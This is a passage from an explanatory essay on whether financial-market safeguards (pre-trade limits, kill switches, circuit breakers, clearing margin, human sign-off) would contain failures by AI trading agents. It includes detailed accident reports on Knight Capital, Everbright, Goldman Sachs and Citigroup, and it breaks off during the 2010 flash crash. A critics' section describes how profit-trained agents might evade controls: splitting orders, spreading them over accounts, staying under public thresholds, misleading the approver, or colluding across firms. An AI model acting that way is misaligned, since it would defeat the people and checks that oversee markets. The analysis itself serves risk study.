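# Whether circuit breakers, kill switches and institutional checks contain automated failures in markets

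## The checks on automated trading and the dispute about them

In automated trading, computer programs decide what to buy or sell, at what price, in what quantity and when, and send the orders. Professionals now normally trade this way. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the EU, treats trading without algorithms as the exception in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Trading programs have failed many times because of coding errors, mistyped quantities and reactions to one another's orders. Brokers, exchanges and clearing houses run a series of checks meant to keep such failures small. People disagree about whether the same checks would contain failures by AI agents, meaning systems built on a learned model that choose and carry out a sequence of actions with little human direction.

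### Inside the firm

Suppose a program at a New York brokerage decides to sell 40,000 shares of a large company at $25 each, an order worth $1 million. Before the order leaves the firm, it must pass pre-trade limits, automatic checks that block an order because of its size, its price or its effect on the firm's exposure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires these checks under Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010).

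The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires a broker's systems to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders that exceed "appropriate" price or size parameters, either one by one or over a short period. The rule gives no figures, so each broker sets its own. The broker must keep these financial limits under its direct and exclusive control, so a client who rents its connection to the exchange cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

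The European counterpart, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more detailed. Practitioners call it RTS 6, and the UK kept a copy after leaving the EU. Firms must set price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and a limit on the number of messages they send. They must also count how many times a strategy has repeated itself. After a preset number of repetitions, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

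These limits act in a fraction of a second, and they are the only check on the route that can stop a bad order before anyone else is exposed to it. But they only test whether an order is abnormal, and many harmful orders are not. A cap of $2 million per order would let the $1 million sale through, and then another forty like it, unless the firm also capped the total. Execution programs usually cut a large "parent" order into small "child" orders, so ESMA expects firms to apply volume and value limits to both, and to check the running total in case the slicing program gets stuck in a loop. One broker's limits still don't cover what the same client is doing through other brokers.

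If the program goes wrong after its orders have gone out, the firm can use its kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it sending new ones. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires only the first of these functions. In an emergency, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, at every venue it uses. To cancel selectively, it must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind it. A separate article requires arrangements for shutting the algorithm down. *Article 12 Kill functionality*, on the legal database Better Regulation, lists the EU text as applicable since 3 January 2018, with no known changes. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention a kill switch, although a US broker may well need one to meet its general duty to manage risk.

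A person or monitoring program has to decide to use a kill switch, so its speed depends on how long they take to notice a problem and decide to act. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of the event, monitored by both the trader in charge and a risk function that does not report to the trader. A kill switch also does not undo completed trades. If a program has sold 400,000 shares by mistake, the firm still owes those shares after using the switch, and buying them back may move the price again. Firms must be able to shut an algorithm down "without creating disorderly trading conditions", which is harder than just shutting it down.

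### At the exchange

The exchange applies the first check that an order's sender does not control. A trading halt is any rule-based stop to trading in one security or a whole market, and a circuit breaker is a halt that a price move triggers automatically. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), the rule for single US stocks, combines a price band with a pause.

Under the LULD Plan, two data processors, which merge trades and quotes from all US exchanges into common feeds, calculate a reference price for each stock. This is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. The price band extends a fixed percentage above and below the reference price.

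| Stock and price | Band, either side of the reference price |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 (S&P 500, Russell 1000, some exchange-traded products), above $3 | 5% |
| Tier 2 (nearly all other listed stocks), above $3 | 10% |
| Either tier, $0.75 to $3 | 20% |
| Either tier, below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

The previous day's closing price decides which row applies. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the bands double for Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks at $3 or below. With a reference price of $25, the stock in the example cannot trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. If selling pushes the lowest offer down to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state". If those offers remain after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute trading pause on all venues and can extend it by another five minutes.

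Because the reference price moves, the bands can miss a slow decline. The reference price updates once the five-minute average has shifted by at least 1 percent, with at least 30 seconds between updates. A sudden drop of 5 percent hits the band, but a stock falling steadily by 1 percent a minute would lose about 26 percent in half an hour without a pause, because the average follows it down. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes dynamic thresholds of this sort from static ones, which measure from a fixed point such as the previous day's close. Dynamic thresholds mostly catch sudden events such as technical faults and typing errors, while static ones mostly catch moves that build up over a day. The US bands for single stocks are dynamic in regular hours, so people have to notice slow declines themselves.

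The price bands also apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Eastern Time, but by January 2026 Blue Ocean and other alternative venues were already trading US stocks overnight (SEC, 2026). Later that year the SEC approved Amendment 27 to the plan, which provides for price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., Sunday night to Friday morning. Under the amendment, there are still no bands in the early morning or early evening.

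The static test in the US applies to the whole market. Market-wide halts were introduced after the 1987 crash, and today's version measures the S&P 500 index's fall from its previous close. A fall of 7 percent (Level 1) or 13 percent (Level 2) stops all stock trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., but does not stop trading after that time. A fall of 20 percent (Level 3) ends trading for the day whenever it happens. If the index closed at 5,000, the next day's triggers are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. Futures exchanges, where traders can buy and sell contracts on the same index, have wide powers of their own to halt trading and generally stop their broad index contracts when all stock trading stops, as the law firm Sidley explained in *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020).

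EU trading venues must be able to halt or constrain trading after a large short-term price move, but each venue calibrates its own thresholds. In both the EU and the US, halts respond only to price. Either a faulty program or bad news can trigger one, and a program that does damage without a large price move will not.

### After the trade

US exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning trades at a plainly wrong price, normally when one of the parties asks for a review within half an hour. Exchange officials compare the trade with a reference price and usually decide within the hour. They have less to cancel now that price bands prevent most wild prices in regular hours, and the LULD Plan's quarterly list records no such trades for the last quarter of 2024. That count leaves out mistakes in quantity. If a program makes the ruinous mistake of selling forty times too many shares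 at a fair price, the trades are not clearly erroneous and its owner gets no relief.

The trade then goes to a clearing house, which becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so neither side depends on the other's solvency while waiting for settlement (in the US, one business day after the trade). The clearing house requires its members to post margin, a deposit based on the losses it might face if a member defaulted. It recalculates margin at least daily and can demand more during the day. Margin links the potential losses from a mistake to the money available to cover them. But a clearing house fully sees only the positions it clears, and it generally demands more margin when prices swing, which is when members are shortest of cash. Position limits, a related tool, cap how much of an asset an account or firm may hold, and they also apply to each account or firm separately.

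Firms also use reconciliation, which compares independent records of orders, trades and holdings to find mismatches. The European Commission's regulation requires firms to check their own logs against those of venues, brokers and clearing members, in real time where the others supply data in real time. This catches lost orders, duplicate entries and positions nobody knew about, but not a bad decision that a program carried out correctly, because the records still match.

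### Where people sign off

Human sign-off, a requirement that a person approve an action before it takes effect, applies at only a few points on this route. RTS 6 requires a designated person to authorise each new algorithm or substantial update, and requires a review before any material change to the live system. If the firm wants to send an order despite a pre-trade block, the risk function must verify the order, and a person must then approve it for that specific trade only. In the example, somebody approved the trading program, perhaps months earlier, but nobody approved the sale of 40,000 shares.

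Some firms have a trader confirm orders before they go out, but ESMA maintains that the rules on algorithms still apply to this trading. It also distinguishes a "soft block", a warning that a trader may override, from a "hard block", which a trader should not be able to get around by editing the parameters or splitting the blocked order into pieces small enough to pass.

Approval at deployment assumes the program will not change afterwards. ESMA counts retraining a machine-learning component as a change that may require new testing, and it warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that no one tested. For a system that learns continuously, it is hard to say which version the person signed off.

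Supply chains have rough equivalents of some of these checks. Companies that let software reorder their goods can cap the size of an order, require a buyer's approval above a certain sum, and reconcile the purchase order with the delivery note and the invoice. Their main protection is redundancy, such as extra stock or a second supplier to use when one source fails. They have no equivalent of a market-wide halt, because there is no central exchange that could stop everyone's orders for a component at once.

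### What counts as containment

From here on, a failure counts as contained if the failing firm survives, prices recover, and other institutions are not seriously harmed. Regulators have similar aims. According to *Market Access*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, Rule 15c3-5 is meant to protect the broker's own finances, those of other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system.

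The tests are worth keeping apart because real cases pass some and fail others. In 2012, Knight Capital's faulty software nearly destroyed the firm while the wider market carried on, an outcome that someone concerned with the financial system may call a success but the firm's shareholders would not. Each check also bears mainly on a different test. Halts mainly affect whether prices recover, pre-trade limits whether the firm survives, and margin whether the loss reaches anyone else.

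### The argument that the checks will hold

1. Automated systems have failed in markets many times, and the damage has mostly stayed bounded.
2. The checks act on orders, prices and positions, which are the same kind of thing whether a simple program, a person or an AI agent produced them.
3. Different bodies run the checks, at different speeds, so a failure that gets past the broker still has to get past the exchange and the clearing house.
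4. Regulators repair the checks when a failure exposes a gap.
5. Failures of AI agents will therefore stay bounded too.

This argument combines points made mostly by regulators and exchange operators. ESMA comes closest to the premise that the source of an order does not matter. It notes that some firms now use reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI to generate trading signals, and that conventional algorithms turn those signals into orders, often with no human intervention. It would have firms take the signals into account when they calibrate existing pre-trade limits, and it does not propose a new kind of check. There is some evidence for the point about repair. LULD replaced a cruder rule that paused a stock after a 10 percent move in five minutes, and the overnight bands follow the same pattern. In the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the LULD Plan's operators found no need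 to recalibrate the daytime bands, but they were assessing their own scheme over only one year.

None of these bodies asserts the conclusion about AI agents, so defenders of the checks have to infer it from past failures. ESMA's briefing is non-binding guidance on how to comply with rules that, as ESMA acknowledges, do not specifically address AI.

### The argument that they will not

Critics can grant that past damage was bounded. They reply that the systems that failed were simple, and that capable agents could defeat the checks in either of two ways. One concerns agents acting across many institutions:

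1. Each check covers one firm, one security, one index or one clearing house, and most work over seconds or a single day.
2. AI agents at many institutions can do harm together while each stays within its own limits, because they share a model or a data source, or because competition pushes them all in the same direction.
3. A firm that stops its own agents loses business to those that carry on, so firms will be slow to use the brakes they have.
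4. Harm can therefore build up without triggering any check, or trigger one only when stopping has become very costly.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave the best-known version in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*. In his main scenario, companies hand management, and then most other work, to AI systems. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and outcompete those that keep people in charge. Their products are useful and their shareholders do well, so people with the power to stop them have little reason to. By the time people agree that the companies' aims no longer match their own, they depend on the companies too heavily to switch them off. Critch defines a "robust agent-agnostic process" as one that leads to the same outcome whichever agents carry it out. If he is right that such processes exist, a kill switch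 is the wrong tool, because it removes one agent and leaves the process running.

The essay presents scenarios without data, and these concern whole economies rather than an afternoon's trading. It supports the claim about competition more than the claim that existing halts would fail to trigger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to markets. It sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists conditions that make them more likely, including network effects, selection pressures and "destabilising dynamics", in which agents' reactions to one another reinforce themselves. One of its real examples is the 2010 flash crash, which complicates the critics' case because the crash was severe but reversed within the hour.

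The other way concerns agents that learn to work around the checks:

1. Training that rewards profit will favour any behaviour that earns the profit without tripping a limit.
2. A capable agent can find such behaviour, for instance by splitting orders, spreading them over several accounts, keeping just inside a published threshold, or misleading the person who signs off.
3. The programs that failed in the past did none of this. They repeated an error until something stopped them.
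4. The record therefore measures how well the checks hold against accidents, and says little about how they hold against evasion.

In their discussion of multi-agent security, Hammond and colleagues also describe agents that combine different abilities to get past safeguards that would stop any one of them. This is plausible because ESMA warns of human traders doing the same thing by slicing a blocked order into smaller ones, and because the LULD formula and the 7, 13 and 20 percent thresholds are public. It is uncertain whether agents do such things unprompted, and how often.

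These two worries need different evidence and have different remedies. The first harm could occur even if every agent respected every limit, so tightening one firm's limits would do little to prevent it. Monitoring activity across firms while the trouble is developing might help. US regulators collect a record of every stock order in a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, but firms have until the next morning to report. The second worry can arise with a single agent at a single firm. A hard block outside the agent's control is a defence against it, provided the block measures the harmful behaviour.

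## Accident reports: automated errors inside one firm

When a fault inside one firm disturbs a market, the regulator's report usually records which checks the firm had and what each did, sometimes to the second. Four well-documented cases are Knight Capital in the US stock market (1 August 2012), Everbright Securities in Shanghai (16 August 2013), Goldman Sachs in US options (20 August 2013) and Citigroup's London trading arm (2 May 2022). All four firms had checks, but most were in the wrong place, produced warnings that nobody acted on, or were overridden by an employee. A few worked, and they account for much of the difference between Knight's loss of $460 million and the losses of $38 million at Goldman and $48 million at Citigroup.

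### Knight Capital

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent these to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's 2012 failure to 2003, when the firm stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if it was switched on again.

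In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an older function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

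On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, the defective code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

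Knight's loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The average is rough because Knight realised the loss as it closed the positions, not as it acquired them. At that rate, a block that took effect after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

Knight had its first chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, orders meant for pre-market trading set off automated emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the open. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

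Knight applied its pre-trade limits too early to catch the error. It checked orders at several points before they reached SMARS, the last program before the market, and the 212 orders passed because they were genuine. The error arose in SMARS, where no control compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. A separate control kept an order's limit price within 9.5 percent of the best quoted price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as all 212 did.

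Knight's bookkeeping came closer to catching the problem. When its systems could not match an execution to the unfilled part of a customer's order, they put the resulting position in a holding account, the "33 Account". This form of reconciliation worked, since the unwanted shares began accumulating there at once. The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order, and the unwanted positions eventually reached more than 3,000 times the limit. When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it displayed no limits, sounded no alarm and lagged when volume was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing positions came from.

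Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning router, although one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much. The technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and more customer orders triggered it.

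In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half the volume. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. Knight's purchases and sales were of similar size, so a general rise or fall in the market would have had little net effect on its positions. Its loss of about 7 percent on them therefore suggests that the prices it had pushed moved back afterwards, although a discount for selling in a hurry would have produced a similar loss. The loss left Knight with less capital than regulators require, and within a year its parent had combined with GETCO, another trading company.

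The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under Rule 15c3-5. A few days later the finance professor Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, objected to part of the reasoning. He thought Knight had made three real mistakes. It left the old code in place in 2003, did not retest it in 2005, and missed a server in 2012. He considered the 2005 lapse the worst and the missed server perhaps the least serious. Since the first two came before the SEC adopted the rule in 2010, he suspected that the agency had found it awkward to fine a firm over one uncopied file and had added a long list of other failings, many of which he thought would not survive scrutiny. In particular, he saw no reason for SMARS to have had its own checks, because a routine that only other programs call does not normally repeat their checks, just as a bank's software does not ask for the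 customer's password at every step. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, added that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, and that some of its findings resembled requirements it had only proposed in March 2013, after the accident.

The charge of hindsight is fair for some of the findings. The SEC argued that Knight could have prevented the accident by acting on the 97 emails, but it is easier to tell which emails mattered after an accident. The password analogy is less convincing. SMARS created new orders, so checking what it sent out is a different job from rechecking what it received, and a simple comparison of shares ordered with shares traded would probably have exposed the fault within seconds. It also doesn't take hindsight to fault Knight for failing to connect its capital limits to order entry, because the text of the rule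 had required this since 2011.

Knight had already had a similar failure in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that it did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. This weakens the claim that the checks improve after each failure, at least when the firm itself makes the repairs.

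### Everbright Securities

At Everbright, a large Chinese broker, the error took seconds. One desk ran a program that compared the price of a fund tracking the SSE 180 index with the prices of the 180 shares in the index. When the fund was too expensive relative to the shares, the program bought the shares, exchanged them for units of the fund and sold the units.

Ouyang's *光大乌龙指* (roughly, "Everbright's fat finger") gives the most detailed account of the fault. A trader asked a programmer how to use the "re-order" button, which nobody had tested. The programmer pressed it to buy 24 individual stocks, but the software called the wrong function and ordered 24 complete baskets of the index, worth about 1 billion yuan each. In the two seconds after 11:05:08, it sent 26,082 orders worth 23.4 billion yuan, or $3.8 billion at the exchange rate CNN (2013) used. Orders worth 7.27 billion yuan were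 filled. *A Dishonest Mistake* (Zhou, 2013) records a different explanation from Everbright's president, who told reporters two days after the accident that the program had received no confirmation of an earlier order and kept repeating it. Ouyang's version fits better with the findings of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), whose spokesperson blamed "program call errors and quota control failure" in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*.

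The "quota" was a pre-trade limit. The trader was authorized to trade 80 million yuan, but a second bug let through orders worth nearly 300 times that amount, and Everbright had no other control to stop them. *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reports that the CSRC found the firm had never included the desk in its internal risk controls and had used the trading system for fewer than 15 trading days, after too little testing.

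The exchange did not stop the orders either. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* explains that each order individually complied with the trading rules on price and quantity. The exchange did not check whether a broker could pay for what it bought, because the law left that to brokers and custodian banks. Its surveillance software issued alerts at 11:06. By 11:07, when the orders had already gone in, staff had traced the buying to Everbright and were phoning its managers, who were out of the office or knew too little to help.

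Officials could in principle have halted the whole market, but they doubted that the law covered the case and thought the disturbance was too short to justify a halt. They let the trades stand because the orders had broken no rule. They also pointed out that an exchange can easily recognise a wrong price, but a very large order at a normal price may be exactly what the customer wants.

Two ordinary features of the Shanghai market limited the damage. Shares could not move more than 10 percent in a day, and several of the biggest banks and oil companies reached the upper limit. The program also used orders that lapse if they cannot trade at the five best available prices, which probably helps explain why more than two-thirds of the total never traded. Accounts differ on how the firm stopped. In Ouyang's account, the trader saw the trades on a monitor at about 11:07 and hurriedly cancelled,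 but according to the headline of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013), the firm cut the electricity.

The Shanghai Composite Index rose 5.96 percent by 11:07 and had given back most of it by 11:15. People trying to explain the rise spread rumours of good economic news, which pushed the index up again, and it was 3.19 percent up at the lunch break. Han, Cui and Meng, in *The Chinese Stock Markets on Trial*, concluded that the market absorbed the orders well but that traders were poor at working out what they meant. By 14:19, when Everbright publicly admitted its error, the index was back where it had closed the day before.

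Everbright limited its own loss at other people's expense, which suggests that a firm can survive an error by passing its losses on to others. Chinese rules barred it from selling the shares on the day it bought them, so when the afternoon session opened, it sold 1.85 billion yuan of index funds and made a large bet on falling prices by selling 7,130 index futures contracts. It put its loss at 194 million yuan, but Ouyang calculated that at the day's closing prices it might have come out more than 50 million yuan ahead, while small investors who had bought near the top lost over 4 percent. The CSRC treated the case as insider trading. It imposed penalties of 523 million yuan, including 87.21 million in confiscated gains (Xinhua, *Everbright Securities faces fines for erroneous trading*, 2013), and banned four managers from the markets for life (Cai, *Regulator sets final penalties for trading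 error by Everbright*, 2013).

Chinese commentators concluded that the market needed an automatic halt. One expert told Beijing Review (2013) that the country should improve its "fuse" mechanism, the rules that suspend a stock during abnormal moves. Even a perfect halt would have acted only after the orders reached the exchange, so it would have helped Everbright less than it helped the investors who bought on rumours.

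### Goldman Sachs

Four days after the Everbright accident, Goldman Sachs introduced software to match its own options orders with clients' orders. Options give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. The firm's orders were supposed to reach an exchange only if certain conditions held. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error made them live orders, each priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of these to the options exchanges in less than an hour before the market opened. Within minutes of the open, about 1.5 million contracts had traded, equivalent to 150 million shares according to Reuters' *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 options trading incident*.

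Goldman had price checks for options orders, but set them much wider before the open than during normal hours. The SEC found that the normal settings would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. The firm also had automatic blocks, which the SEC called circuit breakers, that shut off outgoing orders when too many messages left in a short time, regardless of price. An employee lifted several of these blocks that day. The staff responsible for the blocks did not fully understand Goldman's policy on when to lift them.

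The SEC also criticised Goldman's capital check, although it found that the check's flaws did not contribute to the accident. Goldman calculated how much capital it was using only every 30 minutes, left out several business units for months, and had no automatic way to stop orders once it passed the threshold. A firm losing money as fast as Knight did would have lost about $300 million between calculations.

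The exchanges limited Goldman's loss. A price of $1 was plainly wrong for many of these options, so the exchanges could cancel or reprice many of the trades under their rules on clearly erroneous ones. The SEC put Goldman's loss at $38 million and estimated that it could have reached $500 million without those corrections, as The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reported. If the estimate is right, the exchanges removed more than nine-tenths of the potential loss. Of the four cases, this one best supports the idea that a failure that gets past the broker will face another check outside the firm. But that protection depended on the kind of mistake, since Everbright's orders went through at market prices and its trades stood.

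Cancelling a trade also imposes a loss on the other party. The Shanghai Stock Exchange gave this as one of its reasons for letting Everbright's trades stand, since cancelling them would have hurt those who had sold at high prices.

### Citigroup

Citigroup's failure began with a human error, and it shows how much of a mistaken order the software stopped. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a London trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, more than 7,600 times the intended amount, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in British markets.

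The trader checked a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. But the price feed was down and the software used a price of minus one, so the field showed minus 58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

Citigroup's order system used hard blocks as well as soft blocks, which are warnings a trader can dismiss. At 08:56 the system displayed 711 messages in a single window that showed 18 lines at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 of the messages came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A final window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

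| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The rest went on after the trader dismissed the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| The execution system refused some orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system began some orders and then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
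| These could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Exchanges had executed sales by then | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks thus stopped 56 percent of the order by value, and the soft ones stopped none. The soft limits were tight enough to flag the order. One applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, and the order was thousands of times larger. But its message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" meant the total value of the basket. This warning and the trader's own check both failed because market data was missing, which shows how seemingly separate safeguards can fail together when they depend on the same input.

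The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so a basket of 349 stocks could in theory have reached nearly $700 billion without triggering the limit on value. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since May 2013. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order, but Citigroup had not installed it there in nine years. Since 2018, Citigroup in its own reports and the Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly pointed out weaknesses in the firm's trading controls.

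In May 2018 an exchange rejected one of Citigroup's orders for exceeding the €20 million limit on single orders. Staff split the order into two parts that were each under the limit, and the first part bought 2 million shares in the closing auction with no cap on price. They did not see until too late that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the share price fell back the next morning. The staff had acted in good faith, and the limit had not changed the total they were trying to buy.

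The slow pace of the execution program also did much to contain the 2022 error. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads an order over the day in small slices, so most of the $189 billion it accepted never became visible to the market. Four automatic controls then suspended most of the orders. One of them acted when a share moved too far from its price at the time of the order. Citigroup had widened that control's threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed the change, and the control suspended only eight orders that day.

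The staff monitoring the orders did not help contain the error. Because of planned leave, the team that monitored internal orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error. That desk did not pass on any of the 284 alerts about very large orders. It was busy phoning colleagues and reading news services to find out why European shares were falling. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trading had stopped.

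The trader was the first to notice the error, when a risk screen at 09:07 showed a large and growing bet against European shares instead of the expected bet in their favour. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the whole order at 09:10:30, when it had been active for just under 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4 percent within five minutes of the order's start, though the drop lasted only a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

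Within two weeks Citigroup had set a hard limit of $4 billion per basket for London and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million. A mistaken basket of $1.4 billion, the amount sold that morning, would still fit under the new basket limit, although a working schedule would spread the sales over the whole day.

### What ended each episode

We cannot infer from these four cases how often the checks succeed. Regulators investigate failures that do visible damage, so they publish no report on an order that a pre-trade limit rejected, or on a slow or small loss that nobody traced to a program. The SEC's orders against Knight and Goldman were also settlements, in which the firms neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested the SEC's account. The critics also point out that none of the programs was trying to avoid a check.

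The evidence is thinnest for the containment test about harm to others, one of the three. Regulators wrote each document to judge one firm's conduct and did not add up losses elsewhere. A "yes" in the last column of the table therefore means only that regulators reported no serious harm to another institution.

| Episode | What ended it | Did the firm survive? | Did prices recover? | Did other institutions escape serious harm? |
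|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight: 45 minutes, over $460 million lost | Staff stopped the router after failed repairs | Not independently; it combined with a rival within a year | Probably | Yes, though some traders got worse prices |
| Everbright: about 2 minutes, stated loss 194 million yuan | Staff cut the program off by hand; unfilled orders lapsed | Yes | Yes, within about three hours | Yes, but investors who bought during the surge lost money |
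| Goldman: under an hour of orders, $38 million lost | The orders traded at the open; exchanges then cancelled or repriced many trades | Yes | Unclear; exchanges corrected many of the wrong prices | Yes |
| Citigroup: 14 minutes, $48 million lost | The trader noticed and cancelled | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Yes |

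## Accident reports: crashes that spread across a market

The failures at Knight and the other three firms each began with one firm's mistaken orders. In the crashes below, most of the programs worked as designed, and much of the damage came from how they reacted to one another. Critics expect something similar from AI agents at many institutions, so it matters which checks stopped these crashes and which made them worse.

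### How selling feeds on itself

Many traders have programs that sell automatically when prices fall. A stop-loss order, for example, is an instruction to sell once the price reaches a set level. Each sale lowers the price a little further, which can trigger the next trader's program.

How far the price falls depends on how much further selling each fall triggers. If a fall of 1 percent triggers sales that push the price down another 0.5 percent, which trigger sales that push it down another 0.25 percent, and so on, the total fall is 2 percent. In general, if each fall causes a further fall *g* times as large, the total is 1/(1 − *g*) times the first fall. With *g* at 0.9, a 1 percent fall becomes 10 percent. Once *g* reaches 1, the price keeps falling until the automatic sellers run out or new buyers arrive.

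*g* rises when a given fall in price triggers more selling. It also rises when buyers withdraw, because each sale then lowers the price further. A trading halt does not remove the conditions that trigger the programs to sell, so it helps mainly by giving buyers time to arrive. A broker can't measure *g* with its pre-trade limits, because *g* depends on what everyone else in the market is doing.

### October 1987

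On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage loss. One source of selling was portfolio insurance, a strategy that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. As share prices fell, a fund using the strategy sold more and more stock index futures according to a formula, so that by the time the market reached the fund's chosen floor, gains on the futures would offset any further losses on its shares.

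The formula made sense for a single fund, but it depended on finding buyers, and on 19 October many funds had to sell at once. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, estimated that portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day. Futures fell below the value of the shares in the index, so other traders bought futures and sold the shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. As share prices fell, the formula required the insurers to sell more. Investors who did not use a formula also sold heavily, and economists still disagree about how much of the crash portfolio insurance explains.

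The US had no market-wide halt at the time. The Brady Commission recommended one, and the first version took effect in October 1988, according to Lucy Ackert's *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, published by the Government Office for Science. Trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. Because the thresholds were fixed in points, they represented smaller percentage falls as the index rose. The system was triggered only once, on 27 October 1997, when the Dow lost 554 points, or 7.2 percent. The lower threshold was 350 points by then, a fall of only about 4.5 percent. Regulators switched to percentage thresholds the following year.

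Ackert also describes Lauterbach and Ben-Zion's study of the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange, which did halt trading during the 1987 crash. They found that the halts smoothed the fall and may have reduced the imbalance between buyers and sellers, but did not stop the overall decline.

### 6 May 2010

The 2010 flash crash is the best evidence that a trading halt can break a feedback loop, but many firms' own safety controls made the crash worse. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of their summary.

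Share prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had used some manual trading and algorithms that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time they took about 20 minutes.

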